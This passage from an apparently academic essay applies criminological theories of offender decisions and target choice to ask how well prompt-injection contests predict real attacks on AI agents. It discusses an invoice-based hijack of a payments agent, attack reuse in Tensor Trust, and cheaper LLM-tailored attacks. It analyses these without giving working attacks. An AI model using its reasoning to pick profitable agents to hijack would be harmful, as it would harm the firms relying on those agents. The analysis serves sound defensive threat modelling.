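| Entry | Gets the invoice past mail filters | Writes text that the organisers place in front of the agent | Upward |
| Waiting for the right conditions | Needs someone at the firm to ask the agent to process invoices | Has a suitable request from the start | Upward |
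| Hijack | Can send several messages and choose any profitable action | Often has one message and a fixed action | Downward |
| Aftermath | Must keep the firm and its bank from stopping the payment | At most has to keep the agent's reply from revealing the harm | Upward |
| Exit and cashing out | Must withdraw the money and obscure where it went | Has no money to move | Upward |

When a contest leaves out several obstacles, the upward biases multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the invoices get past the filter, the hijack works on half of those, the bank lets 60% of the resulting payments through, and the accomplice hands over the money half the time. The thief succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 7.5%, of attempts, but a contest that tested only the hijack would report a 50% success rate. The theft would still be worth attempting in the earlier example, where the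 break-even chance was 5%, but two or three more obstacles could make it unprofitable.

Leaving out filters, bank checks and the need to recruit an accomplice doesn't make a contest too hard on agents. Filters and bank checks protect the firm without making its agent more resistant, and another firm may use the same agent without them. These omissions do make the contest a more demanding test of whether the agent itself will obey a stranger, partly because volunteers can devote all their effort to the hijack. However, the contest also restricts the hijack, which makes the test less demanding. These restrictions matter more for the claim that an agent is resistant, because that claim is about hijacking.

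The biases also depend on what the attacker wants. Cornish insists that an analyst must know whether a car theft follows "a joyrider script or an exporting car script". The joyriding script ends soon after the theft. In the version published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the offender drives the car for fun, abandons it on wasteland and sets fire to it. Someone who wants a firm's agent to delete the firm's records likewise doesn't need to turn anything into money, so a contest result exaggerates such a saboteur's success less than a thief's.

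Practice reduces the obstacles offenders face. According to Cornish, experienced offenders prepare alternatives for problems they can foresee, and may reuse a script that works for a while against one location or several similar ones. A thief whose invoice works on one firm can send it to others until somebody blocks it. If a contest credits each break only once, its score understates the damage a single break could do.

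### Attackers who want something other than money

The rule must also cover people who gain no money from an attack. Some of the best evidence concerns booter services, which charge a fee to flood a website or a player's internet connection with traffic until it fails. In a 2018 survey that Edwards and colleagues describe, 41% of the users who answered a question about motives had used a booter to affect an online game or opponent, 26% for political activism and 11% to harm a business competitor. The most common answer, at 60%, was testing systems.

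These percentages may be unreliable, because only 230 of the 59,009 account holders contacted answered that question. Testing is also a convenient explanation for users to give. In a separate study of 11 people who ran such services, the operators stressed legitimate uses, which the researchers interpreted as the operators' way of morally justifying their work to themselves. Still, the answers about games suggest that some people will pay to annoy an opponent even when they have no chance of making money from it.

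For pranksters like these, V is a moment's amusement. The rule implies that they will attack only when it takes little effort. A contest in which volunteers hijack an assistant to make it produce something silly may represent this group fairly well. Some participants have the same motive, although they are probably more willing than a casual prankster to spend hours on an attack.

Political attackers may value publicity, which changes what counts as success. Many of the Arena's tasks required the agent to conceal the harm, so on those tasks the judges would have rejected an attack designed to be noticed. In a survey of 779 US students reviewed by Edwards and colleagues, those who were more willing to deface websites were also more willing to join offline protests and more likely to think that the police did not respond to cybercrime. The belief about the police fits the rule, since it lowers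 q. But the students were reporting what they would be willing to do, and few may ever have done it.

Insiders need less effort to attack a system and are more likely to succeed because they already know it. A study of Dutch registration data compared periods in people's lives and included 870 adults suspected of cybercrime. Having a job was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of cybercrime, but having a job in information technology was associated with a 14% higher one. The rule is a plausible explanation, since any job provides legal income and something to lose, while a technical job also brings skills and access that make an attack easier. The data don't show how many suspects attacked their own employers. An insider at the firm with the payments agent might know which suppliers it pays without question, which would take an outsider days to find out.

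Thrill-seekers complicate the rule because their payoff can depend on the difficulty. If they are drawn to the challenge of defeating a security system, V falls as p rises, and an easily hijacked agent may be too dull to attack. Hardening the agent could then attract some of them while deterring thieves. Contests probably attract more thrill-seekers than ordinary crime does, which helps the resistance claim but weakens the forecast claim.

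Other attackers miscalculate. When users in the booter survey rated their own skill from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 10 and the next most common was 1. Someone who greatly overestimates p will attack an agent that a better-informed thief would leave alone. The rule can still describe that person's decision if it uses the mistaken estimate, but an analyst using the correct figures would predict no attack. A threat model based only on profitable attacks will therefore miss some attempts that earn nothing but can still do harm.

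### Objections to the reasoning offender

If any satisfaction counts as V, an analyst can explain every crime after the event by saying the offender valued it enough. The theory is testable only if the analyst specifies the motive first and then predicts how behaviour will change with effort, risk or reward. Felson and Clarke cite an experiment that did this, in which researchers dropped stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that people were less likely to post the ones that contained money. For AI agents, the equivalent is to write down what each attacker wants before looking at the contest results.

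A more familiar objection is that offenders don't calculate. Becker denies that his approach assumes "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation", and Felson and Clarke describe offenders who consider only a few benefits and risks at a time, often in haste and with poor information. This answers the objection but makes the theory less precise. We can use the rule to predict that a larger payoff or a lower risk will probably attract more attacks, but not that a thief will give up when the chance of success falls from 5.1% to 4.9%.

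Felson and Clarke argue that even angry people respond to their chances in a fight and to how they will look to others. In their example, a man returns from the toilet in a pub to find his chair taken, and his rude request for it leads to a fight. They argue that the fight looks senseless later, but at the time he wants to avoid looking weak in front of others. They add that bigger people are more likely to hit smaller ones and that larger groups tend to attack smaller groups. This is good evidence that violent people notice immediate risks, but much weaker evidence that they weigh distant ones. An employee who hijacks an agent in anger may give no thought to prison.

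The psychologist Richard Wortley objected to assuming that offenders are already motivated. He argued that a situation can create the wish to offend through prompts, social pressure, provocation, and circumstances that make the act seem permissible, and that the person weighs costs and benefits only afterwards. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accept that situations can have this effect but doubt that they do so for most crimes. They defend the assumption of an already motivated offender as a simplification that gives a "good-enough" theory for practical prevention.

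That simplification works less well for contests, because a contest supplies several of Wortley's influences. Its tasks prompt people to attack, its rankings show them others succeeding, and the owner's consent removes the moral objection. Without the contest, many participants might never have thought of hijacking an agent. Contest results can show what people do once they want to attack, but not how many people outside the contest will start wanting to.

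Routine activity theory is especially hard to apply to online crime. A burglar must be at the house while nobody is watching it, but an attacker can plant an email from another continent weeks before an agent reads it. In a survey of 488 US students, those who used the internet more also reported more online deviance. The researchers took this as support for the theory, but Edwards and colleagues point out that more time online doesn't necessarily give people either a motive or an opportunity. The theory's idea of a missing guardian is easier to apply online. In the payments example, the offender's text reaches the target when the agent reads the invoice, and the guardian is missing if neither a person nor a program checks the payment.

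There is little evidence on how well any of these theories describes the most capable offenders. Edwards and colleagues found that many studies asked students or young people about minor or loosely defined offences, and that police data covered relatively few prosecutions. Researchers have therefore tested the theories mostly on people who would struggle to invent a new attack on an AI agent, though the skilled attackers who matter most to the resistance claim may weigh their choices in much the same way.

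### Whether being attacked creates a motive

Many people who offend online have also been victims. In a survey of 6,299 Dutch people aged 10 to 18, reviewed by Edwards and colleagues, victims of online financial crime were more than six times as likely as the general population to report committing it. Offenders gave retaliation as one of their motives. But the overlap could also arise because habits such as spending a lot of time online make people more likely both to offend and to become victims.

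Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, examined what happened after each attack in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protected a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to make other players' models grant them access. Players could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. The records they used contain 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024, including tests that players ran themselves.

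The researchers compared each attack that a player received with up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the time but had not reached that player. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched attacks. Players reused 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them. They also reused 1.0% of near-misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but then added other words, so the attacker won nothing, even though most of these replies looked like successes. Players tended to copy attacks that had won, as the rule predicts, because a proven text raises p and takes almost no effort to send.

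However, losing money did not make players more likely to attack. Players were about as likely to attack someone in the week after an attack on them succeeded as in the week after one failed, with a difference of 0.07 percentage points and a standard error of 0.32. Only 77 of the 3,244 players who attacked others had been attacked before they first did so. Revenge also explains only part of the reuse, since two-thirds of the reused attacks were never sent back to the player they came from.

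Most of the people who reused attacks were already attacking. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, a successful attack was 17.4 percentage points more likely to be followed by reuse than a failed one. Among those who had attacked nobody that week, the difference was 0.4 points.

Chen and colleagues provide good evidence about how attackers choose a method, but much less about how people become attackers. Everyone in the study had joined a game that rewarded attacks, used virtual money and imposed no legal punishment. A business owner who loses real savings to a hijacked agent might react quite differently, seeking revenge or wanting nothing more to do with such attacks.

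The study is more useful on how a working attack spreads. Texts that players had received before they first used them made up 8.9% of the attacks in the analysis but 23.2% of the successful hijacks. Most of these players only had to recognise an effective attack and copy it. The number of contestants who can break an agent from scratch may therefore greatly understate the number of offenders who could break one once a working attack is circulating.

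## How offenders choose their targets

An offender who has copied a working attack still has to choose which agent to use it on. Contest organisers make that choice for their participants, so contest results contain little evidence about how offenders choose. Criminologists have studied which objects thieves steal, and security economists have studied which attacks on computers make money. Both groups find that offenders concentrate on a small share of the targets they could attack.

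### What makes a target suitable

Felson and Clarke list four influences on a target's risk of attack, all defined from the offender's viewpoint: value, inertia, visibility and access (VIVA). Value is what the target is worth to the thief, which may differ from its price. Thieves steal more copies of a current hit from a record shop than of a similarly priced Beethoven recording, because most of them would rather have the hit. Inertia is the item's weight. Thieves take small electronics more often than heavy goods, unless the heavy goods have wheels or a motor. Visibility means that offenders can see the target, and access covers anything that helps them get to it, such as a position near a door.

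*Hot Products* (Clarke, 1999) gives a longer checklist for stolen goods. Thieves most often take goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (CRAVED). "Disposable" means easy to sell or pass on, and Clarke suggests that this alone may determine how much of a product thieves steal. Theft rates can differ greatly between products. In American insurance figures for 2001 to 2003 that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces, theft claims were about 20 times as frequent for the Cadillac Escalade, a luxury SUV, as for the Buick LeSabre.

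Both lists need some adapting for AI agents, because the offender doesn't physically take the agent. The target is what the agent can reach, such as money, data or passwords. Inertia is whatever slows an offender in taking these, such as a daily payment limit.

The table applies the checklists to two imaginary agents. One answers questions on a shop's website and can issue small discount codes. The other is the payments agent from the earlier invoice example. The ratings are judgements of how strongly each attribute would attract an offender. Three of the CRAVED attributes (removable, available and valuable) largely repeat VIVA, so the table doesn't list them separately.

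| Attribute | Shop's chatbot | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Weak: small discounts | Strong: payments of thousands of dollars |
| Low inertia | Moderate: one code per order | Moderate: money moves electronically, but within payment limits |
| Visibility | Strong: every visitor to the website sees it | Weak: outsiders may not know that the firm uses an agent |
| Access | Strong: anyone can type to it | Moderate: anyone can send an invoice, but filters may stop it |
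| Concealable | Weak: the shop records every code | Moderate: a false payment can pass for a real one until somebody checks the accounts |
| Enjoyable | Strong: people can share its silly answers | Weak: few people would find a paid invoice funny |
| Disposable | Weak: a small discount has few buyers | Moderate: the thief needs an account to receive the money, and the bank may reverse the payment |

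Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because offenders want different things. A prankster would choose the chatbot, while a thief who knew about the payments agent would choose that. A contest removes much of the difference between the two targets, because the organisers tell volunteers that both agents exist and give them access.

A careless owner can make an agent a far more suitable target. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that users install themselves and connect to their accounts, and Krebs on Security reports that many have exposed its control page to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that a stranger who found a misconfigured page could read every password and access key the agent used, which would make hijacking the model unnecessary.

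A product's suitability as a target also changes as it spreads. Felson and Clarke divide a product's life into innovation, growth, mass marketing and saturation, and argue that the two middle stages produce the most theft. Laptops became attractive to thieves once many people wanted one, and Felson and Clarke expected the risk to fall when most people could afford one, since a cheap laptop has little resale value. Agents may never reach that safer stage, because an agent that can spend $10,000 remains worth attacking however cheap the agent becomes.

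### Mass attackers and targeted attackers

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, models online crime by separating scalable attacks from targeted ones. In a scalable attack, such as spam, the attacker's costs grow much more slowly than the number of people attacked. In a targeted attack, each person takes separate effort, as each house does for a burglar, so costs grow in proportion to the number of people attacked. Either attacker earns N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for it and V is the average payoff from each victim.

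One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose that it only broke even. For the same $2,800, a targeted attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the US minimum wage, could reach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker needs

(Yₜ ÷ Yₘ) × (Vₜ ÷ Vₘ) ≥ Nₘ ÷ Nₜ

where t stands for the targeted attacker and m for the mass attacker. The right-hand side is about 900,000. Better persuasion cannot close a gap of that size. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. The average victim would still have to be worth about 200,000 times as much to the targeted attacker as to the spammer.

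Personalising the spam is hardly worthwhile either. On the same figures, a 4.5-fold rise in successes would justify spending only a few thousandths of a cent more on each email, so Herley concludes that mass attackers have to automate everything.

A targeted attacker can do better by choosing richer victims, but only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Most people therefore escape targeted attacks, even if their defences are poor, because an attacker would gain too little from them to justify an hour of work.

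Targeted attackers only have to earn more than they could by doing something else, which is easier than matching a spammer's income. If an attempt costs $7.25 in time and has a 1% chance of bringing in $1,000, it earns $10 on average, for a profit of $2.75.

Indirect prompt injection can be a mass attack or a targeted one. Planting text on a web page takes the same effort whether ten agents read it or ten million, but an attacker who imitates a firm's real supplier in an invoice has to research each firm. The shop's chatbot would interest a mass attacker mainly if one text worked on thousands of shops, while the payments agent might be worth targeting individually.

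### Why profitable victims are hard to find

Most internet users ignore security advice and yet escape harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain this. The usual "weakest-link" model has one defender facing one attacker, who finds the easiest way in and uses it. It cannot describe everybody, because two billion users cannot each have an attacker of their own. Florêncio and Herley instead assume a crowd of attackers who want only money, do not know their victims and use each method on as many people as they can. The expected profit from a method is

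(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for it, Gᵢ is the gain from that user, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. The sum includes everyone attacked, even those on whom the method fails, so careful users can protect careless ones by making the method unprofitable.

Their example is a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that an attacker's software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and, independently, the bank username for 1%. The method then opens one account for every million people attacked. If 100 attackers try it on the same million people, they all get into the same account and have to share its contents.

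This protection depends on people being careless in different ways. Agents may vary less, since thousands of firms can run the same model and one family of attacks can work on several models, as happened in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Someone with an attack like that could get a good average return from many agents, even if their owners had nothing else in common.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates how accurately a targeted attacker must pick victims. Suppose a share d of the population would yield a profit, and a share T of attacks must succeed to cover costs. When d is small, the attacker needs a visible sign that is roughly T ÷ d times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one firm in 10,000 has a payments agent that a stranger could rob, and a thief needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the sign must be about 500 times as common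 among those firms as among the rest.

Few tests are that good. By Herley's figures, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it. A thief with an equally good test would succeed in only about one attack in 690. But if one firm in 100 had such an agent, the sign would need to be only about five times as common among those firms as among others, and the same test would be more than good enough. Targeted attacks could therefore become profitable as more firms adopt agents, even if the attackers' skill and the agents' resistance stayed the same.

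The attacker then has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. Herley notes that a thief can use each mule only once or twice, so recruiting mules limits this crime more than stealing passwords does. An agent that can send cryptocurrency removes this limit, because the sender's bank cannot recall the payment. Such an agent would be a more valuable target than one that pays the same sums by bank transfer.

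### Attackers who keep using what works

Attackers can economise on methods as well as on victims. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. A reliable exploit takes a lot of work to write, but reusing it costs little. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that mass attackers are neutral about risk and draw on a shared pool of attack tools. The attackers gradually run out of victims as owners install patches, which are corrections to software. If an exploit works on a share θ of N machines and owners patch at rate λ, it still works on Nθe^(−λt) machines after time t. The attacker puts off building another exploit if

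C ÷ (rN) > [δ ÷ (λ + δ)] × Δθ

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would reach. If both weaknesses are in the same version of a program, Δθ is zero, and any cost at all is a reason to wait. The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and update their tools slowly.

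The researchers tested these predictions on attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers, with up to three years of records for each. Among pairs of successive attacks, repeated attacks on the same weakness were the most common kind, and about 20% of pairs that came 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that attackers used an exploit for two years before replacing it. The clearest exception was a pair of weaknesses in Internet Explorer 7. The exception fits the theory because the code for exploiting one was essentially a copy of the code for the other, so C was close to zero.

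The evidence has limits. The main regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of machines attacked, and the results for server software were mixed. The researchers also could not rule out that attackers updated slowly because few people could write exploits or because the parts of an attack were hard to buy. Their data come from 2013 or earlier.

Other studies also find that attackers leave most known vulnerabilities alone, but estimates of the share they exploit vary widely. Allodi and colleagues cite research that found web attackers using about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or 0.2%. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports an estimate that attackers exploit about 15% of disclosed vulnerabilities, and a lower share of recent ones. It also reports that across most types of software, the top 10% of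 vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks. The two estimates probably differ because they rest on different definitions of exploitation. Neither is current, and both exclude undetected attacks, which are likely to include the most careful ones.

If offenders treat agents as they have treated other software, they will use a few attacks that work widely and ignore most of what contests find. Contests encourage more varied attacks when they reward every new combination of model and task. This weakens the forecast claim, because a contest's successful attacks are probably more varied than those a deployed agent will face. It doesn't affect the existence claim, because offenders could still exploit the weaknesses they ignore.

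Attackers may update their methods sooner against AI agents than against ordinary software. Developers can replace a model for all their customers at once, so an attack may stop working sooner than it would if each owner had to install a patch. A new injection also seems to take much less work than a new software exploit, since contestants in the Arena wrote thousands that worked.

### When an agent is worth a patient attacker

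These models leave out some of the most dangerous attackers. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who target a particular person or want something other than money. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialised groups that study a few valuable targets at length and may use weaknesses unknown to the software's maker. Such groups account for a small fraction of attacks. Allodi and Massacci explain that a general model of these groups is hard to build because nobody can predict their motives and targets, and there is little data to test it on. Where security matters most, Herley still considers it appropriate to defend against every possible attack.

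A high-value deployment may attract attackers like these, who would not be interested in a contest prize. Security Now!'s *The Malicious Use of AI* (2026) reports that a large US law firm recently paid a $20 million ransom. That is more than 2,000 times the largest individual winnings in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest and 67 times the total prize pool of IPI Black. But a large payoff attracts a patient attacker to an agent only under certain conditions.

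The attacker must be able to turn control of the agent into something worth having. Payment limits and reversals can leave a thief with only a few thousand dollars from a million-dollar account. They matter little to a spy or saboteur, who succeeds as soon as the agent sends the file or deletes the records.

The attacker must also know that the agent is valuable. Companies do not have to announce what their agents can do, and from outside a payments agent may look like any other address that receives invoices. Secrecy works better against thieves searching thousands of firms than against a group that has already chosen its victim. A large bank or law firm is an obvious target whether or not it uses agents, and a patient group can spend months learning how its systems work.

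Some group must exist with enough money and patience to do more than the volunteers did. Such groups are few, so a particular company may never face one. Their rarity is a reason to forecast few such attacks, but the resistance claim is about what would happen if one came. Some volunteers may be as skilled as these groups, but the Arena's contestants had three weeks and 13 models to attack, so it could not reproduce a paid team working on one company's agent for months.

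Extra effort must also bring extra success. Successes in the Arena had not levelled off by the end, which suggests that an attacker with more money and time would achieve more. Whether successes would keep rising over months of work on a single agent is uncertain.

For an offender to target an agent, hijacking it must also be better than the other ways in. A well-funded group can bribe an employee, deceive a clerk by telephone or exploit ordinary software, so it may ignore even a poorly defended agent. This objection seems the strongest of the objections while agents only duplicate access that staff already have. It weakens as agents replace staff, because if only an agent reads a firm's invoices, there is no clerk to deceive.

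An agent's value to attackers depends on what they could do through it, how easily the owner could undo the harm, and whether they could get the same result more easily another way. The size of the company that owns the agent is a poor guide to that value. A small firm's agent that can send large cryptocurrency payments may be a better target than a multinational's agent that can only book meeting rooms.

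### Cheaper tailored attacks

Much of the safety of low-value agents comes from the human effort needed to attack them, which AI may reduce. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have almost always had to choose between studying one victim closely and reaching millions with the same crude attack. Language models could automate the close study of each victim.

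In one simplified model, an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the exploit. When that cost is high, attackers need a product with millions of users. If it falls far enough, they can profit from thousands of easily found flaws in products with only thousands of users each. Language models could also raise the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware locks everyone's files and demands payment, whereas an attack using a language model could search each victim's files and base the demand on what it found.

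By Herley's figures, an hour of research on each person costs $7.25, so $2,800 covers 386 people. If software did that research for 10 cents a person, an invented price, the same $2,800 would cover 28,000. With the same 4.5-fold advantage in persuasion, each victim would then have to be worth about 2,800 times as much to the targeted attacker as to the spammer, down from 200,000. Most people would still not be worth that much, but many more small businesses would be.

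A hijacked agent could make tailoring even less work. If it has access to its user's mail and files, it can search them for whatever is worth stealing, so the attacker doesn't need to research the victim beforehand. The attacker could then use one general attack to steal different things from different victims.

Cheaper exploit development would also undermine the work-averse model. Allodi and colleagues show that when a new exploit costs nothing, the model reduces to the all-powerful attacker, who may use any weakness at any time. Automated attacks on agents have lowered that cost somewhat. The search that Nasr and colleagues tested broke most of its targets, though it needed many tries and could learn from the results. An attacker who cannot observe or copy the target would find it harder to automate the work.

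Other costs may fall more slowly. Thieves still need mules to move money out of banks, and better-written emails don't stop a bank from reversing a transfer. Once tailored attacks become cheap, more attackers will compete for the same victims, and frequent attacks will alert defenders. Owners can also use language models to find and repair weaknesses first. The case studies by Carlini and colleagues are good evidence that models can make such attacks feasible, but weaker evidence of how many criminals will find them profitable.

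Making it easier to tailor attacks to a particular agent probably raises the risk most for agents of middling value. A spy agency could already have people study a bank's agent for months, and a shop's chatbot has little to steal however easy the attack becomes. But a small firm's payments agent may have been safe only because attacking it wasn't worth an hour of someone's time.

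## Whether non-offenders can stand in for offenders

A stand-in is a non-offender whose behaviour someone uses to infer what offenders would do. Contest participants serve as stand-ins whenever a reader treats their success rate as evidence about crime. Organisers choose the participants' targets, while thieves choose their own, but participants may still find the same weaknesses as thieves. Criminologists have tested such substitutions by giving burglars and law-abiding people the same task, and software researchers have tested them by checking whether different people find the same flaws.

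### Three senses of representativeness

Stand-ins can represent offenders only on a stated measure, and they do so if the two groups would score nearly the same on it under the same conditions. In symbols, this means |m(S) − m(O)| ≤ ε, where m(S) is the stand-ins' score, m(O) is the offenders' score and ε is the largest difference that would not change the conclusion.

People who call a crowd representative may mean that its members resemble offenders in age, skills and motives. They may mean that it chooses the same targets, methods and goals as offenders, and gives up at the same point. Or they may mean that it finds the same weaknesses. A crowd can do this without being similar in the other two ways, because a locksmith and a thief can have little in common and want different things from a house, yet both will notice that the back window doesn't lock.

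The overlap between the weaknesses that volunteers and offenders find can be measured in two ways. Coverage is the share of the weaknesses found by offenders that volunteers also found, and relevance is the share of the weaknesses found by volunteers that offenders also found. Suppose that volunteers find 80 weaknesses in an agent, offenders find 10, and eight are common to both. Coverage is 80% and relevance is 10%. A developer who repaired everything the volunteers reported would fix eight of the 10 weaknesses the offenders found, but someone who used the volunteers' list to predict attacks would be wrong about 72 of the 80 weaknesses on it.

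The resistance claim requires volunteers to achieve high coverage of the attacks offenders would try, and the forecast claim requires them to make the same choices offenders would. The existence claim requires neither. None of the claims strictly requires the volunteers to be offenders themselves, although people who resemble offenders are presumably more likely to make similar choices.

### What burglars notice

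Wright, Logie and Decker (1995), in *Criminal Expertise and Offender Decision Making*, showed photographs of houses to active burglars and 35 non-offenders and asked which houses would make attractive targets. They then gave everyone a surprise memory test in which some of the houses had altered physical features. The burglars had focused on a different mix of features than the non-offenders and were better at recognising them. Sex, age, race and socioeconomic status did not explain the difference, which seemed to come from the burglars' experience.

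Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning on the job*, report that across this experiment and a similar one from 1992, burglars did best, followed by other offenders, police officers and then students. The police officers' knowledge of crime was evidently no substitute for experience of committing it.

Photographs can test what people notice but not what they do, so Nee, White and colleagues staged mock burglaries in a real house and in a simple computer model of it (*New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*). They compared six former burglars, who had each committed several hundred burglaries, with six postgraduate students. In both versions, every burglar went in at the back and every student at the front. In the real house, the burglars spent a median of 58% of their time in the areas with the most valuable goods, compared with 20%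 for the students. The two groups took similar numbers of items.

The 2019 experiment was larger and had better comparison groups. The researchers recruited 56 experienced burglars and 50 other offenders in prisons. They found 55 non-offenders through job centres and community centres with food banks, so that all three groups would have similar incomes and occupations. Each participant explored a virtual row of five houses, chose one and burgled it.

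| Measure | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Average distance covered before entering | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Average number of items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Average value of items taken | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The burglars differed most clearly from the two comparison groups in their choice of house. They favoured end houses, which are easier to enter and leave. Both comparison groups chose end houses about 40% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

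The difference in rear entry is less certain than Nee and colleagues report. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, not the published 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the groups behaved alike. The gap is also far smaller than the six to none in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different houses, but the earlier gap may have been so large partly because the researchers compared burglars with students.

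Inside the house, the burglars took goods that were on average 27% lighter and less bulky than the non-offenders' goods. The value of the hauls did not differ significantly between groups, though the burglars' average was the lowest. The non-offenders had taken large televisions and computers, which a real burglar would struggle to carry away unnoticed, so total value was a poor measure of skill. The three most valuable small items were in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet. Fourteen or fifteen burglars found each of them, compared with six to eight of the other offenders and six non-offenders.

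The experiment may exaggerate burglars' expertise. Seventeen of the 56 burglars had no burglary conviction, so the researchers decided whether to count them as experts partly by how knowledgeably they talked about burglary during or after the task. Burglars who had learned little from experience were therefore less likely to be included.

A criminal record alone seems to bring less expertise than practice at burglary. On several measures in the virtual street, the other offenders fell between the burglars and the non-offenders. Roth and Trecki (2017), in *Burglary Expertise*, asked burglars and other offenders to judge photographs of homes. Similar factors influenced both groups, and the burglars showed only "hints of expertise". Recruiting people with unrelated convictions would probably do little to make a contest more realistic.

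If expertise comes from practice, contest participants differ from the non-offenders in these experiments, who had presumably never burgled a house. The busiest contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had each attempted thousands of hijacks, and they are probably at least as good at hijacking as most thieves. But a contest gives them little practice in deciding whom to attack, what to take and how to get away with it, and burglars stood out in these kinds of decisions.

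The burglars were also less comfortable with the task than the non-offenders. On a scale from 1 (completely comfortable) to 10 (completely uncomfortable), they averaged 5.2 and the non-offenders 2.5. Nee and colleagues infer that the simulation reminded the offenders of real crime but was harmless play for the non-offenders. Contestants are likely to be as relaxed as the non-offenders, so they may try things that would make a thief nervous.

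### Students and imagined crimes

Most research on criminal decisions does not include offenders. Bouffard and Exum (2013) note in *Rational choice beyond the classroom* that tests of rational choice theory commonly use university students. The students typically read about an imaginary crime and say how likely they would be to commit it. Critics doubt that students make decisions the way offenders do, and that people would do what they say they would.

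The case for using students rests on Becker's view that offenders have much the same basic motivation as everyone else. If so, students should respond to risk and reward in the same direction as offenders. *Deciphering decision-making* (2019), a dissertation, offers some support. It compared students and offenders on drunk driving, robbery and fighting, and indicated that people consider costs and benefits.

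*Beyond the “Science of Sophomores”* is less encouraging about using students in place of offenders. The researchers measured how various drawbacks and benefits of crime related to students' stated likelihood of offending, then repeated the procedure with offenders in institutions. The two groups appeared to consider different things and to make their decisions differently. But the offenders were also younger and in custody, and either fact could have affected their answers, so the differences may not come from a greater willingness to commit crime.

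These findings are compatible, because two groups can consider the same benefits and drawbacks but weight them differently. Volunteers may therefore correctly show that people attack less when an agent becomes harder to hijack, yet give up much sooner than thieves would. Forecasting how many thieves the added difficulty would deter requires knowing the size of the effect as well as its direction.

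The doubt about imagined crimes is harder to answer. In one experiment, undergraduates said whether they would cheat on a hypothetical online exam, and minutes later took a difficult online test for course credit. Their stated intentions predicted actual cheating no better than chance. The researchers assumed that high scorers had cheated, so they may have misclassified some honest students, which would hide part of any real relationship. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will do what they say they would.

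Contests avoid this problem for the hijack, which participants carry out instead of imagining, but not for the decision to offend. Nobody in a contest decides whether to rob a stranger, and a survey asking contestants what they would do with a working attack outside the contest would have the same weakness as the student surveys.

Scholars have also objected that researchers usually choose the possible responses to a survey scenario in advance, instead of letting participants describe what they themselves would do (Bouffard, Niebuhr and Exum, 2025). Contests that fix the harm in advance restrict participants in the same way.

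### How often two people find the same flaw

Software allows a more precise test of whether people find the same weaknesses, because companies keep records of reported flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measures rediscovery, which occurs when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. It counts duplicate reports in records from two browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. The records covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. At least two parties had reported 340 of these flaws, or 12.7%.

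Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits from a private group that finds flaws and keeps them secret. The exploits used zero-days, which are flaws with no publicly released fix. The researchers measured how often outsiders found and disclosed flaws the group already held.

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. They separated flaws in the stable versions that the public uses from flaws in the development versions that mainly testers use.

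| Study | Flaws | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, serious flaws in stable versions | 10.8% |
| | Firefox, serious flaws in stable versions | 14.0% |
| | Android, serious flaws | 21.9% |
| | OpenSSL, medium severity or above | 3.5% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable versions | 8.63% |
| | Chromium, development versions | 4.26% |
| | Firefox, stable versions | 9.27% |
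| | Firefox, development versions | 12.37% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's zero-days | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, about 40% in 14 years |

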